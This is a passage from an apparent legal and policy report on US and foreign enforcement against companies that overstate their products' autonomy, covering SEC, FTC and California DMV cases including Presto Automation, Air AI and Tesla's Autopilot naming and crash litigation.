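A company that sells shares by overstating its product's autonomy may be committing securities fraud. The United States has no special law against this, so the SEC in civil cases and federal prosecutors in criminal ones apply the same rules as they do to false claims about any other product. In 2021, for example, the truck maker Nikola settled with the SEC for $125 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The allegations included a promotional video in which a prototype seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill.

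### What the authorities must prove

The main provision is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the SEC applies through its Rule 10b-5. The SEC must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, that the statement was material, and that the defendant acted with "scienter", meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. Prosecutors must prove these elements beyond reasonable doubt, and also that the defendant acted wilfully. Private investors who sue must prove the same elements as the SEC, and also that they relied on the statement and that it caused them a loss.

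Under a test that the Supreme Court set in 1988, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. An automation rate will usually pass this test if a company plans to grow without hiring, because the rate determines what each task costs. In the earlier example, where the company charges $0.50 per task, a fall in the automation rate from 95% to 90% cuts the profit per task from $0.30 to $0.20.

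When a company obtains money by selling securities, the SEC can sue under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which only requires it to prove negligence. A company that raised money by citing a false automation rate it should have checked can therefore break the law even if nobody there meant to deceive anyone.

### Vague praise, figures and half-truths

No fact can disprove a founder's claim that a product is "revolutionary". Courts call such praise puffery and assume that reasonable investors ignore it. In a passage quoted by Electrek, the judge in a suit against Tesla applied the rule that "vague, generalized assertions of corporate optimism" are not grounds for liability. But if a company says its software completes 95% of orders, a court can check that figure against the company's own records. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their claims vague, although investors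 learn more from figures.

Nisli points out in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the boundary between marketing and a material misstatement becomes unclear when a company exaggerates something real. A company that claims 95% of its tasks are automated, when the actual figure is 90%, might defend its claim by saying that it measured in a good month.

Rule 10b-5 also prohibits omitting a material fact if the omission makes what the speaker did say misleading. What Nate said about "edge cases" could therefore be true and still break the rule if people were completing nearly all the other purchases too. Silence alone generally doesn't break the rule, so a company that never mentions its workers can be in a safer legal position than one that mentions them but plays down how much they do.

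### Presto Automation

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is the fullest official account of overstated autonomy. Presto, the drive-through ordering company, accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto's main business had been tablets that let diners pay at the table. In November 2021 it agreed to merge with Ventoux, a Nasdaq-listed shell company set up to buy another business. Presto wanted investors to see it as an AI company with room to grow, so it promoted Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-throughs. When the merger closed in September 2022, a private share sale raised $55.5 million, most of which went to Presto. Another sale raised $9.5 million in May 2023.

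Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology owned by a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" in filings and mentioned Hi Auto only in limited ways, such as by referring to a partnership. Ownership mattered to investors because Presto could lose its supplier. In August 2023, staff at an investment bank were still asking whether Presto could continue to serve its largest customer without Hi Auto.

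Presto then introduced its own system at other customers' restaurants. Software turned the driver's speech into text, and a worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. Software then converted the confirmation into speech. The system could not process an order without the worker.

| Version of Presto Voice | Orders that needed a remote worker | What Presto told investors |
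|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's technology, from November 2021 | Some, but the SEC gave no figure | 95–99% "automated order completion" |
| Presto's original system, from September 2022 | All | "Eliminates" human order taking; "non-intervention" above 95% |
| Presto's advanced system, on trial from June 2023 | About 70% | In November 2023, that over 70% of orders needed a worker |

The automation rate was therefore zero for Presto's original system and about 30% for the advanced one. Presto reached 95% by counting only interventions by restaurant staff. That figure would be useful to a restaurant owner who wants to know whether employees can do other work while the system takes orders. But investors also needed to know about the remote workers, whose total wages would grow with the business.

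Even by its own measure, Presto was doing less well by December 2023, when it disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and only some reached 95%. Hi Auto had supplied the figures for its system, and Presto had not verified them. The SEC also found that Presto knew too little about how much Hi Auto relied on people to claim that the units using Hi Auto's system eliminated human order taking.

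In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against the term "automation rate" because "it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the stock had understood the published rates to count any human intervention, and learned otherwise only from a filing that November. The analyst said the missing information would have mattered to the stock's rating, which makes it hard to call the wording a technicality.

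Presto corrected its statements in stages after it learned of the SEC's investigation. On 11 October 2023 it disclosed that remote workers entered and corrected orders. On 17 November it said that more than 70% of orders needed the workers. On 14 December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced system, and that every order needed the workers at most of the other restaurants. The November correction had therefore still overstated the product's autonomy.

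The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2), along with rules on accurate reporting and internal controls. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. The executives' messages look like evidence of something worse than negligence, but the SEC chose a charge that required it to prove only negligence, and issued its order against the company alone.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating these provisions but did not fine it. In its summary of the case, the SEC (2025) attributed the lack of a fine to the company's cooperation and its efforts to put things right. The order also mentions Presto's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares in August 2024, and a week before the order Presto (2025) announced that investors had bought its assets at auction. A fine would probably have reduced what was left for its creditors.

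The commentator Liz Dunshee was "pretty sure" that this was the first AI-washing action against a company that files public reports, according to The D&O Diary, a legal blog.

### Cases about AI but not autonomy

In March 2024, the SEC reached its first AI-washing settlements, with two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia claimed that its machine learning could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and paid $225,000. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", and paid $175,000. The SEC (2024) said that both had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. It charged them under the Investment Advisers Act, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024). The charges did not concern how much work people did.

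Joonko, a recruitment start-up, was a more ordinary case. CoinGape's *SEC Charges AI Startup Founder Ilit Raz for Defrauding Investors $21M* reports the SEC's allegation that Raz, the founder, lied about the company's customers, revenue and number of active candidates. Federal prosecutors brought their own charges, according to GRIP's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud*. The SEC called the alleged scheme "old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

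Kubient, an advertising company, overstated the ability of the software it sold to detect when bots, not people, were viewing advertisements. In a complaint summarised in BCLP's *Artificial intelligence stays in the SEC’s cross hairs*, the SEC alleged that Kubient's chief executive, Paul Roberts, fabricated reports of successful tests shortly before the company went public. Roberts pleaded guilty in the criminal case, which prosecutors described as an accounting fraud, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

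The new cases of 2026 follow the same pattern. Several involve companies accused of misleading investors about their business or technology:

- In April, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against the former chief executive and former chief financial officer of iLearningEngines, which marketed itself as an AI education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud.
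- In August, GenesisAI and its founder settled allegations that they had negligently misrepresented projected revenue, the company's valuation and demand for its AI marketplace. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), they raised over $5.3 million, and the founder agreed to a $50,000 penalty and to repay another $50,000 plus interest.
- In February, the SEC alleged that C-Hear and its former chief executive had misrepresented the company's technology and hidden her criminal convictions, as it set out in the SEC's *C-Hear, Inc.; Adena Harmon* (2026).

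Other cases concern investment schemes marketed as using AI. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) covers a suit against Nathan Fuller, who allegedly promised profits of more than 100% in as little as 21 days from AI trading bots. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) reports that the SEC has accused two shell entities of taking $12.5 million through a fake AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. Ramil Palafox, who was charged in 2025, was sentenced to 20 years in prison in February 2026. According to Nisli, he had raised about $198 million partly by advertising an AI "auto-trading" platform that did not exist.

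These promises resemble Presto's because a bot that trades by itself would be autonomous. But Presto's customers got their orders, and the deception was about who had entered them. Palafox's company did little or no trading by any method, so his investors would have been no safer if he had promised them human traders.

The lack of a new autonomy case in 2026 is weak evidence that companies have stopped exaggerating, because the SEC is bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to 30 September, down from 456 and 583 in the two years before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). In October, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said it was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). He spoke amid worries about an AI bubble and circular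 deals between companies, and his stated concern was accurate disclosure in general.

The SEC has no specific rule on AI disclosure. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) describes nonbinding guidance from 2024, in which SEC staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. An advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI, but that recommendation isn't binding either.

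### Suits by investors

Investors can also sue on their own, usually as a class of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 15 in 2024. Cornerstone Research notes that this pace would produce 30 in 2026, but filings can slow in the second half of a year. In 2025 there were 12 in the first half, according to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), and apparently only four in the second. Most of the 2026 suits concern matters other than autonomy claims, such as AI development and data centres, and none concerns autonomous vehicles.

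In an older suit that does concern autonomy, shareholders of General Motors (GM) sued over statements about Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, and the judge had to decide what several common phrases meant. According to the ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, told investors in October 2021 that Cruise's cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Executives at both companies also called the cars "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous". The shareholders alleged that the cars needed frequent help from people, including remote operators.

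GM argued that all these phrases meant only that the car had no safety driver. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar accepted this for "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous". GM had repeatedly explained the terms that way, and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators in a safety report. But she held that a reasonable investor could take "the human out of the loop" to mean no human input at all. GM and Cruise had not disputed that people were involved in operating the cars.

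This distinction is sensible, but it lets a company protect itself by disclosing that it uses remote operators without saying how often they help. Investors need that figure to estimate costs.

The ruling decided only which claims could continue, not whether anyone at Cruise had committed fraud. In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an account by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. Those claims were about whether Cruise could already run a commercial robotaxi business. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) explains that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged some misstatements on this point, but that GM and its executives had not made them.

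Shareholders who sue must explain in detail why a statement was false, usually before they can obtain the company's internal documents, which is very hard when the company has hidden its workers. Tesla investors alleged that the company had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive without human intervention, but a judge dismissed the claims in 2024. Law360 reports that the investors had offered no specific facts from the time of the statements to show that the technology could not achieve "zero-intervention drives". Such wording is hard to disprove, since a car that needs help on most trips may still complete some without it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal (Perera, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, 2025) and then refused to rehear the case (Mealey’s, *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

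Investors in GigaCloud, a company that claimed to use "complex AI software", did better because employee witnesses supported their allegation that the company relied on manual computations and needed 100 IT staff to maintain them. The judge found this specific enough to support a claim that the statement was false. Law360 examined nine rulings on requests to dismiss AI-related suits, including those against GM, Tesla and GigaCloud, and found that judges had granted every request at least in part. Where a dismissal was only partial, the remaining claims could continue, so investors did not lose all nine cases.

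### Uneven penalties and untested limits

Existing fraud law has been enough to bring charges over overstated autonomy, but the penalties in AI-related cases depend little on how far a company exaggerated. Presto said it had eliminated human order taking when people were entering every order, and it paid nothing. Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 for claims that had little to do with autonomy. Penalties clearly depend on how much money the defendant has left and what else the defendant did. Palafox's 20-year sentence reflects the more than $57 million he took for himself, so it is almost no guide to the penalty for a founder who claimed a false automation rate but spent the money on the business.

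Because companies have settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Quinn Emanuel considers the outer limits of liability "ill-defined". Nate's case is the first of its kind to head towards trial. It could show whether a jury treats a "success rate" as a claim about automation, and whether mentioning "edge cases" is enough to warn investors. It is less likely to settle how large an exaggeration must be to create liability, because the alleged gap between the claimed rate of more than 90% and the actual automation rate of almost zero is so wide.

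Many smaller exaggerations may never reach a court. Start-ups that raise money privately from wealthy or professional investors usually have to file only a short notice with the SEC, which doesn't routinely review their pitch decks. Nisli warns that a fraud can go undetected for some time if no investor or whistleblower comes forward. Presto, by contrast, made its false claims in public reports that it had to file.

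## False autonomy claims made to customers

A company that overstates its product's autonomy to customers can break the law without meaning to deceive anyone. The main US rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and does not have to prove intent. Most securities fraud cases do require proof of intent or recklessness, although the SEC had to show only negligence for its charge against Presto Automation.

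### What makes a claim deceptive

Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably. A claim is material if it is likely to affect whether people choose a product or how they behave with it. A car feature's name could therefore be material because it affects how closely drivers watch the road, even if nobody bought the car because of the name.

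The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

This matters for autonomy claims because they are often ambiguous. A restaurant owner could take a promise of ordering with "no staff" to exclude only the restaurant's own employees, the only people Presto counted, or to exclude remote workers as well. If remote workers enter the orders and restaurant owners could reasonably take the promise to exclude them, the seller can't defend the claim by saying it meant only the restaurant's employees. The test is what is reasonable for restaurant owners because the FTC considers the group that the advertisement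 targets.

The test also protects sellers from unreasonable readings. The FTC's example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration too, but when one company used the phrase "electronic miracle", among other inflated claims, to sell a television antenna, the FTC rejected its defence that the phrase was puffery.

A company that falsely advertised that no people were involved would struggle to argue that its customers got what they paid for and didn't care who did the work. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, because a business is unlikely to promote a feature it thinks customers don't care about. The argument is stronger if the company never mentioned who did the work, because the FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive. Even then, many customers would want to know that strangers could read their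 orders.

The FTC also says it thinks carefully before bringing cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products need customers to come back. This reasoning doesn't work well for hidden labour, because a shopper can easily tell whether the jeans arrived but not whether a person or software ordered them. The need for repeat business therefore encourages the company to do the job well, but not to be honest about how it does it.

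### Evidence before the advertisement

Companies must also have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it, a requirement known as substantiation. The FTC (1984) calls this evidence a "reasonable basis". If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as tests, the company must have that evidence. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable.

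Suppose a company advertises that its software settles 95% of customer queries without staff. The FTC would have to establish the real automation rate to prove the claim false, but to prove that the company lacked substantiation, it would only have to show that the company had no good reason to believe the figure when it published it. Without such a reason, the company would have broken the law even if the real rate turned out to be 96%, although the FTC says it often wouldn't be appropriate to sue over a claim that proved true.

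This rule suits autonomy claims particularly well because outsiders can't see who did the work. A company that handles every query can usually record whether a person acted on it, which is much cheaper than a clinical trial or a crash test, so it would have a poor excuse for advertising an automation rate it had never measured. The harm from a false claim also matters. A company should need stronger evidence to tell drivers they can look away from the road than to tell office workers they can stop checking transcripts.

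In September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had not tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer when it gave advice and generated legal documents. The company had also not hired lawyers to check the product's quality, according to the FTC. The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the same order, DoNotPay can't claim in its advertisements that the product matches a human lawyer's work without adequate evidence to support the claim. The dispute was mainly about capability, but a customer who believed the claim would also have thought it safe to use the product without a lawyer's supervision.

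Companies need evidence about the product itself, not just people's impressions of it. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, has objected to AI companies supporting productivity claims with users' perceptions instead of measurements. Such perceptions can be wrong, as they were for the students who called an ordinary mouse "smoother" after hearing that it used AI. The division's decisions don't have the force of law, but regulators and customers' lawyers can cite them.

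### Air AI

The FTC's main case about software that could supposedly work without people is its suit against Air AI, filed in Arizona in August 2025. The company sold business coaching, software and licences to resell the software, mostly to small businesses and people who wanted to start one. Its most prominent product was a program, sometimes called Odin, that talked to customers by phone. DLA Piper (2025) notes that Air AI advertised the program as able to "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications".

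The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) reproduces a slide from an Air AI marketing video that compares the company's program with an average sales representative. According to the slide, the human representative takes holidays, burns out and requires "a management team", while the program works around the clock, trains itself and "requires zero management". A business can supposedly hire 100,000 of the program's representatives "at the tap of a button". Elsewhere, Air AI claimed that the program could do a full-time agent's entire job.

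According to the complaint, some buyers never got access to the program. For those who did, it often couldn't make calls, book appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. Customers also had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months trying to build an agent that could discuss a few floor plans for a building company. The agent read private parts of its script aloud, hung up on people and invented answers to questions the script didn't cover. He gave up without showing it to the company.

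Air AI's customers, rather than hidden workers, allegedly had to make up for the missing autonomy by writing the scripts and watching for mistakes. Unlike Nate's investors, they could discover this, but usually only after paying. The company charged $15,000 to $30,000 for its coaching and software package and $25,000 to $100,000 for a licence. The FTC alleges that Air AI took about $19 million in total, and that individual customers lost as much as $100,000.

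The FTC accused Air AI of inventing earnings and refusing refunds it had guaranteed, as well as making false claims about its software. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers by email that the business was "completely out of cash", but it went on selling licences. Overstated autonomy may not account for the whole $19 million, since some buyers may have cared more about the promised income or the guarantee.

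The parties settled before trial, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The FTC asked the judge to approve the settlement in its *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), dated 24 March. According to the FTC, the settlement includes a judgment of $18 million, but the company and its owners must pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. Digital Policy Alert adds that payment is due within 60 days and that the reduction depends on the defendants' sworn statements about their finances.

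That payment comes to about a quarter of a cent for each dollar that Air AI allegedly took. It would not fully refund even one customer who lost $100,000. The order would probably help future customers more than past ones, because it bans the owners from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services.

### Growth Cave

Growth Cave promised people who wanted to sell an online course that an AI program called GrowthBox would "automate nearly 100% of the process". DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) quotes the FTC's reply that users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages that the software sent to potential customers. If those are three of the main steps in selling a course, GrowthBox automated far less than 100% of the steps. It may not have automated the whole process for any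 course, because every course needed the user's work.

The case ended in January 2026 with another large judgment, for $48.6 million, that the defendants couldn't pay in full. They had more assets to sell than Air AI's owners did. The FTC required one chief executive to sell a multimillion-dollar house and the other to sell a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari, with the proceeds going towards refunds. The orders also prohibit misleading claims about the use of AI.

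Both companies sold business opportunities, which may partly explain why the FTC pursued them. Getting refunds is slow when a case relies on Section 5 alone and the company won't settle. The FTC must first win an administrative order and then sue in federal court, as DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains. The FTC's suit against Air AI also relied on its telemarketing and business opportunity rules. An app that secretly used workers but delivered what its customers ordered might break neither rule. Its customers would also be less likely to complain, so such cases may be rare in the FTC's record even if the practice is common.

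### Counting the cases, and the Rytr reversal

Law firms disagree on how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. DLA Piper counted 13 between the start of 2024 and 21 May 2026, and said seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker, writing for Holland & Knight, reported "more than a dozen" in 2025 alone but didn't list them. Two-thirds of the way through 2025, Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* called the Air AI case only the third under the Trump administration. Fleischaker's total may include settlements of older cases or a wider range of conduct.

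None of these is a count of false autonomy claims. DLA Piper's thirteenth case concerned three marketing firms that sold an "Active Listening" tool, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the tool didn't exist and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers. DLA Piper counted the FTC's three complaints as one case, so another firm using the same definition of AI washing could reach a different total.

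In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service to generate customer reviews. It set that order aside a year later, after the White House told it to look for orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. Customers might have used the tool to write fake reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that anyone published one, or that Rytr knew of any such use.

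This changed little for companies that exaggerate their own products' autonomy, because the FTC had never accused Rytr of doing that. The order explicitly supports action against companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do, citing DoNotPay as an example. The FTC repeated the point when it announced the decision.

The reversal did narrow when a company is liable for giving others the means to deceive. Suppliers of general-purpose tools with legitimate uses now face less legal risk, but the change does not protect suppliers of misleading sales material. The FTC used this theory of liability in the Active Listening case against the two smaller firms, which had allegedly given the third firm its marketing material. A software supplier that gave resellers a brochure with a false automation rate could face the same charge.

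### California's case against Tesla

Tesla's advertising in California led to the most important official decision on whether a product's name can overstate its autonomy. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating in 2021, according to EVMagz. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence in Tesla's marketing from May 2021 that described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

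Tesla had given the DMV a different description. In November 2020 one of its lawyers wrote to the department that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving Capability was an autonomous system. In a second letter that December, Tesla said it expected the final version of its feature for driving on city streets to remain at Level 2, where a driver must supervise at all times. The transparency website PlainSite obtained the letters and published them in March 2021. The classification benefited Tesla because California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads but not to test driver assistance.

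The two descriptions are technically compatible, because a company can design a system to drive itself eventually while admitting that it can't do so yet. But a buyer would have had trouble telling from the marketing sentence that it described an aim, and the letters make it hard to argue that Tesla was confused about what its cars could do at the time.

The DMV filed formal accusations in November 2023, and the case went to a five-day hearing in July 2025. That November, Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox (named in De Alba, 2025, *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*) proposed a decision against Tesla. She found the two names misleading and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's California manufacturing and sales licences.

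On 16 December 2025 the California DMV accepted her findings but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

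Tesla met the deadline by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, and the California DMV confirmed on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that neither suspension would happen. The decision changed Tesla's wording without interrupting its sales. It also awarded no money, unlike the Benavides verdict, in which a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

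The new name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is an awkward compromise, because "Full Self-Driving" describes a car that drives itself and "Supervised" means that the driver must watch it. The DMV accepted that the name makes the need for supervision clear enough, though the FTC's principle that a qualification may not cure a misleading headline gives some reason for doubt. European regulators seem to have wanted more, since Tesla dropped its "self-driving" branding there in October 2026 to satisfy them, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

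Tesla also sued to overturn the decision, in a complaint dated 13 February 2026, just before the 60 days ran out. Electrek asked why the company would fight a ruling it had already obeyed (*Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). One plausible reason is that others suing Tesla could cite an official finding of false advertising. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla calls the order "deeply flawed" and wants the Los Angeles County Superior Court to cancel it. The case number is 26STCP00629 (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

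According to EVMagz, Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could operate without supervision. The strength of this argument depends on the legal test. Under a rule like the FTC's, a regulator need only show that a claim is likely to mislead, and the telephone survey in which nearly half of drivers thought "Autopilot" made it safe to let go of the wheel would be useful evidence. If the court required proof that particular buyers had misunderstood, the DMV would have a much harder case.

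### Why the buyers lost their class action

In a separate suit, Tesla customers claim that the company falsely advertised on its website that all its cars built since October 2016 had the hardware necessary for full self-driving. They say this persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work as promised. The alleged deception is about future autonomy. A buyer could know that the car needed supervision at delivery and still expect a later software update to remove that need.

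In 2025 District Judge Rita Lin let groups of California buyers sue together, reasoning that thousands of them had probably seen the claim. Tesla appealed, arguing that there was no proof every class member had viewed the web page, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

On 16 October 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Tesla and decertified the classes. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before buying. A class action lets one trial settle a question for everyone in the class. If some people bought after reading the web page and others after a test drive or a friend's recommendation, the court can't decide for all of them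 at once whether the page misled them. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* also attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all the buyers saw the same statement.

The panel did not decide whether Tesla's claim was true, and the underlying case continues. But losing the class makes the buyers' claims much harder to pursue. Suppose each buyer overpaid by $5,000, and proving that the hardware was inadequate would cost $200,000 in expert evidence. A class of 10,000 buyers with $50 million at stake could easily afford the experts, but a single buyer could not, even with an excellent case.

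The buyers' lawyers said the panel hadn't fully appreciated how important the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing. The US Chamber of Commerce, which supported Tesla, had warned that the original ruling would raise costs by allowing overbroad and meritless class actions. It would be unfair to compensate people for a statement they never saw, but requiring proof of exposure for everyone favours companies that spread a claim over websites, showrooms and interviews instead of printing it on a box. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers are asking the full court to clarify the standard and let them proceed as a class.

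### Laws about the words themselves

This is less of a difficulty with a product's name, because nearly everyone who buys a feature sees its name. Several governments have restricted the words carmakers can use, so that regulators don't have to rely entirely on general advertising law.

| Place | What the rule restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Names and descriptions implying that a Level 2 feature makes a car autonomous | In force since January 2023 |
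| Britain | Reserved terms for vehicles without official authorisation, and marketing likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself | Became law in May 2024; in 2025 the government planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027 |
| China | Terms such as "autonomous driving" for driver assistance, and exaggerated claims about it | Ministry instruction in April 2025; draft written rules in August 2025 |

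California's SB 1398, passed in 2022, prohibits names or descriptions that would lead a reasonable person to think a partly automated feature lets the car function as an autonomous vehicle. The law applies this general test rather than listing forbidden words. It also requires carmakers and dealers to give buyers of new cars a separate notice of what the feature does and its limits. A violation counts as misleading advertising, so the DMV can act against the company's licence, as it did in the Tesla case.

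Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes two kinds of misleading marketing a criminal offence. The first is marketing other vehicles with terms that ministers have reserved for those the government has authorised as self-driving. This offence has no practical effect until ministers choose the terms, on which the government consulted in mid-2025. The second is marketing that is likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, whatever words it uses.

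A list of words gives companies clear instructions, but they can invent a name that isn't on it. Pictures and tone matter too, as the experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist" suggests, and a list of words wouldn't cover a misleading photograph. The general offence could, though prosecutors would have to persuade a court that the photograph was likely to confuse people. Britain therefore has good reason to use both the list and the general offence.

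China acted fastest. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control, killing three people. Less than three weeks later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 car industry representatives and told them not to exaggerate what such systems could do. According to news reports, it also told them to stop using "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. In August the ministry and the market regulator published draft rules against names and marketing that suggest a driver-assistance system can drive by itself.

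California took more than four years to go from an investigation to a decision about one company, which is now contesting the decision in court. China's approach reached the whole industry in an afternoon, but gave carmakers much less opportunity to argue that a particular name was accurate. All three sets of rules apply only to vehicles, so a company that calls its shopping app or AI agent "fully autonomous" still has to satisfy only general advertising law.

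## Who is liable when claimed and actual autonomy differ

A false claim of autonomy can increase the maker's liability when somebody gets hurt, because people who believe a machine can operate without supervision expect it to be safer than it is. The best example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami found against Tesla in August 2025. A false claim can also hide who is responsible, because nobody asks who was operating a machine that seems to have acted alone.

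### The crash in Key Largo

The two sides agreed on most of the facts, which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarised before the trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road a few miles from his home, with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering.

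McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign. The car's sensors detected the sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound a warning or brake. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot switched off with a visual alert, and the car did not record why. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides, 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

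McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. He had not read the owner's manual, which said to use the steering feature only on highways and with full attention. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because he wasn't paying attention, an event called a "strikeout". He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day's final drive.

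But McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. He knew he was the driver, but he expected the car to compensate for his lapses. Many drivers in the AAA Foundation experiment had a similar mix of beliefs.

### Advertising that the driver may not have seen

In a 2016 video, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. That year its chief executive, Elon Musk, said cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers and that their radar would detect anything dense in the way, even "an alien spaceship". McGee had probably watched videos about the car online, but there was no evidence that he had seen this one or heard what Musk said.

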